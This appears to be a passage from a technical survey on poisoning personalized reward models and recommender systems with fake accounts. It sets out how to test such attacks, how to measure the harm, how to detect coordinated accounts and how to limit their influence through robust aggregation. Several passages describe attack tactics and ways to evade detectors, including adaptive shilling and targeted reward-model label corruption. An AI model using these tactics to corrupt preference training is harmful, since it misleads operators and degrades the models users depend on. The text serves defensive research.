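*VirusCascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how spillover changes with distance. Language models with written memories play the users and items in its recommender, as in that of Hu and colleagues. The researchers added one user with a distinctive claim in its memory, removed that user after one round and let the system continue. On average, 33.6% of the 12 users who shared an item with the planted user adopted the claim, compared with 25.8% of the 25 users one step further away and 6.7% of the remaining 63. The most distant group was five times as large as the nearest, so both had about four adopters.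 A test should therefore report the number of people affected at each distance as well as the rate.

### Choosing the data

UltraFeedback-P, the source of the simulated users in the CoPL experiments, is a good starting point because the tester knows each user's taste group and can work out which answer that user prefers in any pair. The dataset has no booking site to promote, so the tester has to add one, for example through 260 extra pairs (about 1% of the survey) in which one answer mentions the site and the other does not. The tester would decide beforehand how often each group prefers the answer without the mention, and would keep a separate set of such pairs for testing.

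The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets contain preferences from real people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* used 1,029 PRISM users, with a median of 15 test pairs per user, and 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs per user. PRISM participants held their own conversations, so two people rarely judged the same answer, and a preference graph built from the data would have few paths between users. The tester can therefore use PRISM to test spillover through a shared basis or shared weights, but it is poorly suited to testing message passing unless the tester merges similar answers into one node. Before using Community Alignment for a graph model, the tester should count how many answers have more than one labeller.

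The tester also has to check that the model personalizes at all. One way is to score each user's test pairs with another user's weights. On synthetic data with planted tastes, *Reward Basis Decomposition* found that a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than someone else's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. If a model fails this check, an attack will affect all users in much the same way, so comparing taste groups will reveal little.

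A hybrid dataset, made by planting preferences in real data, could avoid the problem. When the researchers planted one preference in PRISM's answer embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM's users have enough labels for a model to learn a strong preference. Planting several would give the tester known groups while keeping real text and realistic numbers of labels. The unaltered data remain useful as a check, although *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) cautions that the answers people preferred in PRISM are only a proxy for what they would find acceptable elsewhere.

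### Training matched models

Each comparison needs three models, all trained from scratch. The clean model learns only from honest users. The poisoned model also learns from the fake accounts. The placebo model learns from honest users and the same extra accounts, but these accounts now label the same pairs the way honest members of the group they imitate would. This adapts a control from Hao and colleagues, who found that nobody adopted the planted user's claim when that user made the same choices but left out the claim.

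Comparing the poisoned model with the placebo isolates the effect of the false answers, because the two have the same accounts and number of labels. Comparing the poisoned model with the clean model shows the operator's total loss. The placebo also allows random seeds to be matched properly. With the same seed, all three models start from the same weights, but only the poisoned and placebo models can train on data in the same order, because the clean model lacks the 100 added accounts.

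Training results vary between seeds, so the tester has to repeat every comparison. Choi and colleagues used three seeds, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* used five. Xie and colleagues averaged ten runs, changing the target items and the fake users' starting profiles as well as the seed. CoPL's accuracy for new users had a standard deviation of 0.54 points in the two-group test. If the differences between matched models have the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is ±1.3 points with three repeats, ±0.7 with five and ±0.4 with ten.

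The tester should vary the number of accounts and the number of labels separately. For the survey with 10,000 honest users, a small set of budgets could be:

| Fake accounts | Labels per account | Total false labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 800 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 32 | 3,200 |

Comparing the settings with 800 labels shows what the attacker gains by splitting them between more accounts, and comparing those with 100 accounts shows the effect of adding labels. The test should also vary the number of honest labels on the target topic. *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) found, in a simulation of online reviews, that manipulation did the most damage where honest reviews were scarce.

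Testing five budgets with five seeds each requires 25 poisoned models and 25 placebos per design. To save computation, the tester could run every setting on CoPL's graph network and train the language model only for the most damaging ones. This screening would miss an attack that works mainly through the language model's shared adapter, so the tester should also train the language model for at least one setting that looked harmless on the graph network.

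At least one attack should be adaptive, with as much knowledge of the model and its defenses as the threat model allows. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a program that directs fake users over several rounds. The program adjusts their behaviour based on the recommender's responses, slows down when the recommender seems to suppress the target, and keeps some accounts idle so they don't all act together. To reproduce this attack, the tester has to retrain the reward model between rounds and let the attacker see some of its outputs.

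### Measuring the harm

All the measures use only honest users. If the fake accounts were in the test set, a model that had learned their false preferences would score higher for predicting them.

Accuracy is the simplest measure. Let $T_v$ be the test pairs of honest user $v$, and let $A_v$ be the share of them in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer that $v$ prefers. For a group of users $G$, the change in accuracy is

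$$\Delta A(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{v\in G}\left(A_v^{\text{poisoned}}-A_v^{\text{reference}}\right)$$

where the reference is the placebo or the clean model. The attacker's success is the change in the target's win rate:

$$\Delta W(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{v\in G}\left(W_v^{\text{poisoned}}-W_v^{\text{reference}}\right)$$

The win rate $W_v$ is the share of test pairs on the target topic in which $v$'s model gives the target answer the higher reward, whether or not $v$ prefers it. Accuracy can stay the same while the win rate rises if the model was already wrong about some users and now makes different mistakes.

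Both measures miss changes that are too small to reverse a comparison. Spillover includes them:

$$S_v=\frac{1}{|T_v|}\sum_{(a,b)\in T_v}\left|p_v^{\text{poisoned}}(a\succ b)-p_v^{\text{reference}}(a\succ b)\right|$$

If the predicted probability that a user prefers the plain answer in a pair falls from 0.73 to 0.55, accuracy does not change, but the pair adds 0.18 to the sum. Retraining on slightly different data also shifts predictions, so $S_v$ will be above zero even without an attack. The tester can estimate this background by comparing two placebo models whose extra accounts labelled different pairs, then subtract it from $S_v$.

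Distance from the fake accounts needs a finer scale than a count of links. In the survey with 100 fake accounts, almost every honest user is within four links of one. A better measure of exposure adds up the weights of the paths:

$$x_v=\sum_{f}\left(\hat A^2+\hat A^4\right)_{vf}$$

The sum runs over the fake accounts $f$, and $\hat A$ holds the normalized weight of every link, ignoring sign. The tester can rank honest users by $x_v$ and report the average spillover for each tenth of the ranking. For a shared-basis model, the tester can replace $x_v$ with the overlap between an honest user's weights and the fake accounts' weights.

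Testers should also report results separately for each taste group and for users with few labels. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) found that the least active fifth of users were easier to influence than users in general. *PAFO* (2026) reports that personalized reward models predict minority styles much less accurately than majority ones, so people with minority tastes may have low accuracy even before an attack. If a group's accuracy is already close to 50%, it has little room to fall, so win rate and spillover are more informative for that group.

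New users need a separate test because their reward models depend on what the system learned from existing users. The tester gives each new user the same eight honest labels in the poisoned and reference models, then repeats the test with 16 and 32 labels. Some new users should have labels on the target topic, and others should have none. If the damage stays the same as labels are added, it probably comes from shared parts of the model that a new user's labels can't change.

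### Controls that isolate the shared structure

To check whether the graph spread the attack, the tester should train several other models on the same data. A rise in the target's win rate is not enough evidence, because the same labels might have done as much harm in a simpler model.

| Control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| One reward for everyone, same fake labels | Damage from pooling labels without personalization |
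| Personalized model without a graph, same fake labels | Damage that message passing adds or prevents |
| Separate model for each user | Mistakes in the test itself |
| Random answers from the same accounts on the same pairs | Damage from noise alone |

If the target's win rate rises by 12 points in CoPL but by only 7 when CoPL learns its user embeddings without the graph, message passing accounts for the other 5 points. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) gives a reason to expect some difference between designs. It attributes strong poisoning in one type of recommender to the way the system builds each item's representation from all users' ratings, which lets a new fake profile immediately affect everyone's scores.

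Separate models share nothing, so an honest user's results must be identical with and without the fake accounts. If they differ, poisoned data has leaked into something common to all users, such as the choice of learning rate. These models may predict badly with only eight labels, but their accuracy does not matter for this test. A sample of users is enough, which reduces the number of models to train. In one comparison, Choi and colleagues trained separate models for only ten users per group.

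Using identical labels isolates the effect of a model's structure, but it doesn't show which model is safest. An attack optimized against CoPL may work poorly against a model that learns a single reward, so a fair comparison of security also requires testing each model against the strongest attack the tester can find for it.

Testers must compare a poisoned personalized model with an unpoisoned personalized model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found that personalization without any attack could reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. A tester who used an ordinary reward model for comparison would mistakenly attribute that loss to the attack.

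### When the average hides the damage

Choi and colleagues tested new users with 50 pairs for each of 100 people, or 5,000 pairs in all. At an accuracy of 62%, the sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{5000}}=0.0069$$

or about 0.7 percentage points. This assumes that the 5,000 results are independent, but a model that misjudges someone's tastes will tend to be wrong on many of that person's pairs. With $m$ pairs per user and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.02 raises the error to nearly 1 point.

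Suppose the attacker's topic makes up 1% of the pairs, and accuracy on it falls from 62% to 30%. The model is now much worse than chance on that topic, but average accuracy falls by only 0.01 × 32, or 0.32 points. *AlignPoison* (2026) uses the same reasoning from the attacker's side, multiplying the chance that a user encounters the targeted situation by the attack's success in it.

Scoring both models on the same pairs reduces the noise, but not enough to detect the damage reliably. If retraining also reverses the result on 250 of the other pairs, about half in each direction, the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of about 16 pairs. The attack causes a net loss of 16 correct answers, which is no larger than that random variation.

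Attackers can produce this pattern deliberately. *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's safety-related internal features to choose which preference labels to corrupt. With 5% of labels poisoned, the model became clearly worse at judging safety, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed stable. A cruder selection method damaged both, so a general test would have been more likely to detect that attack.

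The remedy is a separate test set for the target topic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

pairs on that topic. The last column of the table allows for five pairs per user with a correlation of 0.05.

| Fall in accuracy | Independent pairs | Five pairs per user |
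|---|---|---|
| 62% to 30% | 35 | 41 |
| 62% to 52% | 381 | 457 |
| 62% to 57% | 1,508 | 1,809 |

The formula treats the two models' results as independent, so scoring both models on the same pairs will usually require fewer pairs than it gives. If the topic makes up 1% of test pairs, finding 457 relevant ones by random sampling would take about 46,000 pairs. Writing relevant pairs specifically for the test takes less work. The pairs should differ from one another, because having 400 users judge the same ten would mostly measure how the model handles those ten.

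Choi and colleagues' test of existing users is much larger, with ten pairs for each of 10,000 people. A topic that makes up 1% of those pairs would have about 1,000 results, enough to detect a ten-point fall if the tester reports the topic separately.

### How the test can mislead

Simulated users are often too uniform. In UltraFeedback-P, every member of a group applies the same priority, and Dong and colleagues note that synthetic users are perfectly consistent, whereas real people probably agree with their own earlier choices no more than 90% of the time. This could bias the test in either direction, because uniform groups are easier to imitate but their members also support one another's labels more reliably. If each user's label departed from the group's preference 10% of the time, two members would agree on 82% of pairs instead of all of them. The tester can add such errors and give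 users mixtures of tastes. Alternatively, the tester can use several public reward models as users, as Barreto and colleagues did with eight, so that the preferences do not come from a single scoring rule.

Fine-tuning a clean model on the fake labels takes less compute than retraining, but it measures a different effect. A short update may preserve most of what the model learned from honest labels and understate the damage, while a long one on mostly false labels will exaggerate it. For CoPL, the tester has to retrain both stages, because updating only the language model would miss the fake accounts' effect on the user embeddings. An operator who updates the live model in small steps should test that procedure as well.

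Testing with only a weak attack can make any model look safe. In tests by Xie and colleagues, random profiles had almost no effect on LightGCN, while the strongest attack with the same number of accounts raised the hit rate by more than half. Attacks optimized against one model can also lose much of their effect on another. The tester should therefore optimize at least one attack against the actual reward model, even if a real attacker would have to use a substitute model.

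If a developer adjusts a detection threshold until it catches the test attack, the result shows only that the threshold fits that attack. The developer should choose the settings on one set of attacks, freeze them, and measure the damage from attacks that have different targets and build profiles differently. The developer should then test attacks optimized against the frozen defense, as researchers have done with defenses for graph networks.

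## Detecting fake and coordinated users

An operator who identifies fake accounts before training can keep their labels out of the reward model. In a survey of poisoning in recommender systems, Wang and colleagues divide detectors into three families. Supervised methods learn from accounts already known to be fake or genuine, clustering methods look for groups that differ from other users, and confidence-based methods estimate how likely each account is to be malicious. Researchers designed most of these detectors for star ratings or clicks, and many have much less evidence to use when users only choose between two answers.

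### False alarms

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 users are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 fake accounts and 495 honest ones, so 15% of the 585 flagged accounts are fake. If every user gave eight labels, deleting all 585 accounts would remove 3,960 honest labels along with 720 false ones, and ten fake accounts would remain. For at least half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest users.

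A second test helps if it uses different evidence. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 fake accounts and about 25 honest ones would fail both tests, so 77% of those accounts would be fake. Two statistics calculated from the same eight labels will share many of their errors, so combining them will help much less.

### Statistics for single accounts

Some of the oldest detectors measure how far a profile's ratings depart from everyone else's. One common statistic is

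$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{N_i}$$

where $n_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ rated, $\bar r_i$ is the mean rating of item $i$, and $N_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $N_i$ gives more weight to items with few ratings, which are the easiest to manipulate. Another statistic is a profile's average similarity to its nearest neighbours, since profiles from one script tend to resemble each other. The average attack lowers the first statistic, and varied filler lowers the second.

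With preference labels, the closest equivalent of rating deviation is the number of labels that contradict the model's predictions. Suppose each user labels eight pairs, and every pair has a reward difference of 1. Honest users then make the less probable choice 27% of the time, or on 2.15 pairs on average. A fake account that behaves like an honest user on six pairs and contradicts the model on two target pairs averages 3.6 contrary labels. A detector that flagged accounts with four or more would catch 51% of these fakes but also flag 14% of honest users. If 1% of accounts were fake, fewer than 4% of the flagged accounts would be fake. An attacker can evade this detector by always making the more probable choice on the six ordinary pairs, which leaves the account with two contrary labels, slightly fewer than the average honest user.

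Principal component analysis finds the main directions along which users' ratings vary together. A detector from 2007 flags the accounts that contribute least to these directions, because profiles filled with near-average ratings reflect few real tastes. An attacker can evade it by copying the tastes of real users. In the two-group CoPL survey, the method would also have too little data, since users label on average only 0.03% of the pairs. An operator could analyse the learned user embeddings instead, but data from the fake accounts would have helped train those embeddings.

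Every preference label has one winner and one loser, so the average, range and entropy (a measure of how varied the ratings are) are the same for every account and can't help identify fake users. The number of labels is also the same if everyone gives eight. The operator can still record how long an account takes over each pair and how often it chooses the answer on the left, but a careful attacker can randomize both.

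### Joint detection and recommendation

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, trained a detector and a recommender together. Their system, GraphRfi, works as follows:

1. It describes each user by features of their behaviour, such as the number of products rated, the mix of high and low ratings, the days between the first and last rating, and the votes other people gave their reviews.
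2. It runs one round of message passing between users and items. Each message combines a node's embedding with an embedding of the star rating, and a small network decides how much each message counts.
3. It predicts the ratings and calculates each user's average squared error.
4. It passes the user's new embedding and average error to five decision trees. Each branch sends the user left or right with a learned probability, so the trees together give a probability $p_u$ that the user is genuine.
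5. It adjusts all the parameters to reduce the combined loss, then repeats from step 2.

The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}p_u(\hat r_{uv}-r_{uv})^2+\frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}-\log P(y_u)$$

where $E$ is the set of ratings, $U$ the set of users, $r_{uv}$ and $\hat r_{uv}$ the actual and predicted ratings, and $y_u$ the user's known status, fake or genuine. The first term gives less weight to ratings from suspicious users. It also gives the system a reason to lower $p_u$ for anyone whose ratings are hard to predict, including honest people with unusual tastes. The second term counteracts this only as far as the known statuses are correct.

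Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on reviews from Yelp and Amazon in which 30% of users counted as fraudsters. Precision is the share of flagged users who are fraudsters, and recall is the share of fraudsters that the detector flags. The table also shows the estimated precision if only 1% of users were fake and the detector's error rates stayed the same.

| Detector | Yelp: precision, recall | Yelp: precision at 1% fake | Amazon: precision, recall | Amazon: precision at 1% fake |
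|---|---|---|---|---|
| REV2 | 78%, 68% | 8% | 55%, 57% | 3% |
| DegreeSAD | 92%, 92% | 22% | 64%, 63% | 4% |
| OFD | 94%, 99% | 27% | 94%, 98% | 27% |
| GraphRfi | 99%, 99% | 68% | 97%, 99% | 41% |

REV2 calculates reliability scores from the ratings alone, DegreeSAD uses the popularity of the items each user rated, and OFD applies decision trees to behaviour features. GraphRfi also detected simulated random, average and love/hate attacks with precision of at least 96% and recall of at least 98%. However, Zhang and colleagues created these attacks by changing the ratings of users already marked as fraudsters, so other clues, such as the timing of their reviews, could still have revealed these users.

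The definition of a fraudster is another weakness. On Yelp, fraudsters were users with any review that the site's own filter had marked as fake. On Amazon, they were users whose reviews had received at least 20 votes, fewer than 30% of them for "helpful". An honest reviewer with unpopular opinions could meet the Amazon definition. GraphRfi's listed features also include the share of helpful votes, so its Amazon results may partly reflect access to the same quantity used to label fraudsters.

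GraphRfi is trained on labels that mark some users as genuine or fake, and an attacker can exploit mistakes in those labels. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) added fake users equal to between 0.3% and 2% of all users, each with 15 ratings. They assumed that an earlier screening had identified 30% of these accounts and passed the rest as genuine. As training continued, GraphRfi's fraud scores for the accounts that had passed fell almost to the level of real users' scores, because the detector was trained on those accounts as examples of genuine users.

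### Agreement within groups

Comparing individual accounts with each other reveals almost nothing in the CoPL survey, because two users have on average only 8 × 8 / 25,993 ≈ 0.0025 pairs in common. When two users do share a pair, agreement on it is weak evidence that they are connected, since two honest users chosen at random in the two-group survey would agree about 75% of the time.

Pooling the comparisons over a group gives more evidence. If $s$ accounts each label $n$ of the survey's $P$ pairs, the expected number of cases in which two of the accounts labelled the same pair is

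$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{n^2}{P}\approx\frac{(sn)^2}{2P}$$

With 100 accounts and eight labels each, there are about 12 such cases. Randomly chosen honest users would agree in about nine of them, while accounts following one script could agree in all 12. Honest users would have about a 3% chance of agreeing in all 12. The number of cases depends on the number of labels, so an attacker who spreads 800 labels over 400 accounts leaves about as much evidence as one who spreads them over 100.

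The calculation requires the operator to know which accounts to pool. There are more than $10^{240}$ ways to choose 100 users from 10,100, and many honest groups will agree perfectly by chance, so the operator first needs other evidence to choose the group. GSD, a clustering method that Wang and colleagues describe, divides each item's rating history into time intervals and treats the people who rated it in the same interval as a candidate group. An operator could similarly pool accounts that registered in the same hour, though an attacker can respond by opening the accounts gradually.

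FRAUDAR, a method from 2016, searches for groups of users that concentrate on the same items. It starts with the whole graph of links between users and items, and repeatedly removes the user or item that contributes least to the graph's density. In its simplest form, density is the number of links divided by the number of users and items. FRAUDAR returns the densest graph it found. Fake accounts can't hide by adding links to other items, because those links don't reduce the density of the suspicious group.

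In the CoPL survey, with each pair treated as an item, the density is 80,000/35,993, or 2.2. Keeping only pairs with at least three labels raises it to about 2.6. If 100 fake accounts put five labels on each of 160 chosen pairs, their group has a density of 800/260, or 3.1, so the search could find it. The margin is small, though, and FRAUDAR's usual weighting narrows it, because links to popular items count for less and the fake labels make their own pairs more popular. With a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5) for a pair with *d* labels, the densities become 1.21 for the fake group and 1.14 for the honest one. If pairs are assigned at random, the 800 fake labels fall on about 788 pairs, and the fake group's density is only 0.9, well below the honest survey's.

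CatchSync, from 2014, looks for synchronized behaviour by checking whether the targets of an account's links are unusually similar to one another, for example in popularity, compared with the targets of other accounts. An attacker can choose more varied targets to avoid detection, and when the operator assigns the pairs, the targets contain no evidence about the attacker. Both group methods are therefore most useful where users choose what to label, which is also where direct promotion is easiest.

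### Trust and account records

SybilRank, published in 2012, uses friendships instead of ratings. It gives an initial amount of trust to accounts that staff have verified, then spreads it through the social network for a limited number of steps:

$$T_{k+1}(v)=\sum_{u\sim v}\frac{T_k(u)}{d_u}$$

Here $T_k(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $k$ steps, $d_u$ is the number of friends of account $u$, and the sum runs over $v$'s friends. SybilRank ranks accounts by their final trust divided by $d_v$. Fake accounts can befriend each other freely, but trust reaches them only through real people who accept their friend requests. On Tuenti, a Spanish social network, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious warranted suspension. An attacker can evade SybilRank by persuading enough real users to accept friend requests.

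A preference graph doesn't have this barrier. Any account can label an answer that honest users have labelled, without their permission. If trust spread through shared pairs in the CoPL survey, 100 fake accounts would soon hold about 1% of the trust, equal to their share of the users, so the ranking would not separate them from honest people. An operator could instead spread trust through invitations or membership of a verified organization, if the service keeps such records.

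Account records can also reveal that the same person or group controls several accounts, through shared payment details, devices, network addresses or bursts of activity. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes blocking automation before a vote counts from finding abnormal users afterwards. In October 2024, its researchers sent 100 automated queries to Chatbot Arena and managed to submit a vote despite the site's defenses.

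*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes work with a leaderboard site's developers to strengthen its defenses. The site already had bot protection, malicious-user detection and rate limits, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from bots. In a simulation, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place, but made 206,000 queries because they voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two shown. Records of skipped comparisons would show this pattern of about 66 queries per vote.

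These records can also make honest users look coordinated, because students on one campus may share a network address and a family may share a device. An attacker can rent separate addresses, pay real people or take over established accounts, so clean records don't prove that an account's labels are honest.

### Mass fake reviews of AI agents

Coordinated feedback can spread far when accounts are almost free. A recent example is ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains and recording feedback about them. It stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet (a blockchain account) and post a review from there.

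In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all such feedback on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 until May 13. For each reviewer, they found the wallet that had first sent it money and traced the chain of funders back to its source. They flagged reviewers that shared a source as coordinated.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
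|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, 800 fake records would cost about $2 to $44. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 wallets supplied nearly all the feedback. Reviewers in the largest groups reviewed many agents in turn, with the same scores and descriptive tags. Xiong and colleagues consider this more consistent with automation than with independent reviews.

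The flagged shares are estimates, because nobody knows who controlled each wallet. Unrelated customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange could look coordinated if their first funds came from one of its wallets, and a careful attacker could avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The study covers numerical scores and did not measure how the feedback influenced anyone's decisions. It does show that deleting flagged feedback can leave very little data. With honest feedback this sparse, an operator would have to stop publishing scores, or collect new feedback, for most agents on two of the three blockchains.

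### When a minority looks like a campaign

A detector that finds coordinated labels may still be unable to tell whether they are dishonest. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, consider training in which separate groups keep their preference data and share only updates to a common model. Standard defenses discard or reduce updates that differ from the majority, on the assumption that honest updates resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues object that a community which genuinely distrusts medical institutions could send the same update as an attacker spreading medical misinformation, and they state that "No existing method handles this". They argue by example and do not test an attack, but the problem also applies to labels held in one place, because a detector that uses only labels cannot distinguish between two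 groups that submit identical ones.

The problem remains when the labels are merely similar. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, study AI agents that remember a user's preferences and have to decide whether a new statement reflects a real change of mind or planted text. They use a standard result from statistics. Applied to preference labels, it becomes

$$\text{share of campaign accounts missed}+\text{share of minority accounts flagged}\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

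where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two groups' label patterns differ. If δ is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of a campaign must also flag at least 60% of the minority.

Pooling labels from several accounts can increase δ. Suppose 1% of randomly assigned pairs involve the booking site, campaign accounts always favour the promotional answer, and members of an honest minority favour it half the time. With eight labels from one account, δ is only about 0.04, mainly because most accounts never see a pair involving the site. With eight labels from each of 100 accounts known to belong together, δ rises to about 0.98. But if the honest minority also always favours the promotional answer, δ is zero however many accounts the operator pools.

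Checking whether users contradict themselves may not reliably separate dishonest or careless accounts from sincere ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found no separate group of bad annotators that an operator could remove. They describe responses as ranging along a spectrum from no real preference to a stable one. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the median annotator's ratings differed by at least 15 points on 37% of similar prompt pairs. Some of those prompts differed in meaning, but even among pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of the inconsistency.

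The less consistent annotators tended to rate content as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not show whether the filtered data would train a better reward model. In an attack, such a filter could do more harm than good, because accounts that follow a script can be more consistent than real people.

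### Outside evidence, trusted users and lower weights

Evidence other than labels can distinguish groups whose labels are identical. Hossain and colleagues prove that asking the user a clarifying question improves decisions when the cost of asking plus the error rate of the answer is below the best error rate achievable without asking. In their setting, the user is honest and someone else planted the text. Asking a suspicious account about its preferences would not help, because the attacker would be the one answering. The operator has to ask for something that is expensive to fake for many accounts, such as proof of a distinct identity or a completed payment.

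Such checks establish who controls an account, but not whether its labels are sincere. In about half of the successful attacks in tests of Hossain and colleagues' system, users had unknowingly pasted the attacker's text into the conversation, so it appeared to come from a trusted source. A bribed user with a verified identity would create the same problem for a reward model. Hossain and colleagues' learned detector let 11.5% of fixed attacks succeed, compared with 20.0% for a simple filter based on the source of the text. When the attacker adapted to the detector, its rate rose to 24.7% and the simple filter became slightly more secure. Account records may likewise be more reliable than a complex score that an attacker can practise against.

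Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing users' updates with those from a small set of trusted participants, called anchors, and filtering out updates that differ too much. They acknowledge that this makes attacks harder without solving the underlying problem. If no anchor belongs to a particular minority group, that group's members will look suspicious. When an operator recruits 100 anchors at random, a group that makes up 1% of users has a 37% chance of having no anchor. With 300 anchors, the chance is still 5%.

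Anchors are more useful for checking a specific suspicion. Suppose a cluster of accounts that prefer terse answers almost always favours the booking site. The operator could verify 50 people with the same preference and ask them to compare promotional answers with plain ones. If 35% chose the promotional answer, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the cluster's near-unanimous support would be unusual. This test depends on finding verified members of the group, which is hardest for small or marginalized communities. A real campaign by committed supporters might also look unusual, so the result justifies an investigation more than automatic deletion.

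Lowering the weight of suspicious accounts does less harm to honest users than deleting the accounts. Lai and colleagues' system, PDR, treats the known labels of accounts as fake or real as uncertain. It initially gives an account that passed the screening a 20% chance of being fake, then revises that estimate during training and lowers the account's weight to match. They tested it with fake users equal to 1% of all users and a standard recommender that learns an embedding for each user and item. On Yelp, the attack raised the target items' average share of users' top-ten lists from 21.4% to 70.1%, and PDR limited it to 30.9%. On Amazon, the attack raised the share from 18.3% to 60.6%, and PDR only reduced it to 53.9%. The attacks were designed without accounting for the detector, so an adaptive attack might do better against PDR.

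Deleting the fake accounts that the screening found sometimes worked no better than GraphRfi alone, because it also removed examples the detector could learn from. An operator can instead keep known fake accounts as examples for the detector and give their labels no weight in the reward model.

Giving flagged accounts less weight still involves a trade-off when fake accounts are rare. In the earlier example, 85% of the 585 flagged accounts are honest. If the operator weights each flagged account by its probability of being honest, the flagged fake accounts keep 85% of their influence. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the influence of all 100 fake accounts, including the ten that the detector missed, to that of 19, but 495 honest people would also lose 90% of theirs.

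In a shared-basis model, the operator can reduce the harm to honest users who are wrongly flagged by still fitting each flagged account's own weights to its labels, but excluding those labels when training the shared directions. These users then still get a personalized reward. But if the detector flags most members of a minority, the model may never learn the direction that distinguishes their tastes.

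## Limiting the influence of any group of accounts

Some fake accounts will get past any detector, so an operator also needs training rules that limit how far any group of accounts can move the model, whoever controls them. Most of these rules come from robust statistics and work best when honest inputs resemble each other and outnumber the false ones. In a personalized reward model, honest users disagree, and fake accounts can outnumber them on one topic even if they are a tiny share of all users.

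### From the mean to Krum

Suppose five honest accounts each supply one number, such as how much they favour plain answers over promotional ones: 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6, but two fake accounts that report −10 lower it to −2.4. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two values from each end here leaves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.43. The median of all seven values is 0.5.

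Often each account supplies a vector instead, such as the gradient of its loss with respect to the shared basis. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean and median treat each entry of the vectors separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. If the operator expects at most $f$ of $n$ accounts to be fake, Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the vector with the lowest total.

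Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare these rules by how close they stay to the mean of the honest vectors, $\bar x_H$. A rule with output $F$ has robustness coefficient κ if, whatever the fake accounts send,

$$\lVert F-\bar x_H\rVert^2\le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert x_i-\bar x_H\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the set of honest accounts. The plain mean has no such coefficient, because one fake vector can move it any distance. The table leaves out constant factors and writes $r$ for $f/(n-2f)$.

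| Rule | κ | With 1% fake accounts | With 40% fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.01 | 6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.02 | 9 |
| Geometric median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.02 | 9 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.01 | 3 |
| Best possible | $r$ | 0.01 | 2 |

All four rules require fake accounts to be a minority, and no rule can provide this guarantee once half the accounts are fake. The trimmed mean also has to drop at least $f$ values from each end, so the operator must guess $f$ in advance. The guarantee weakens as honest users disagree more, because the right-hand side of the inequality includes the variation among honest accounts. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to honest outliers, which a server can mistake for attackers.

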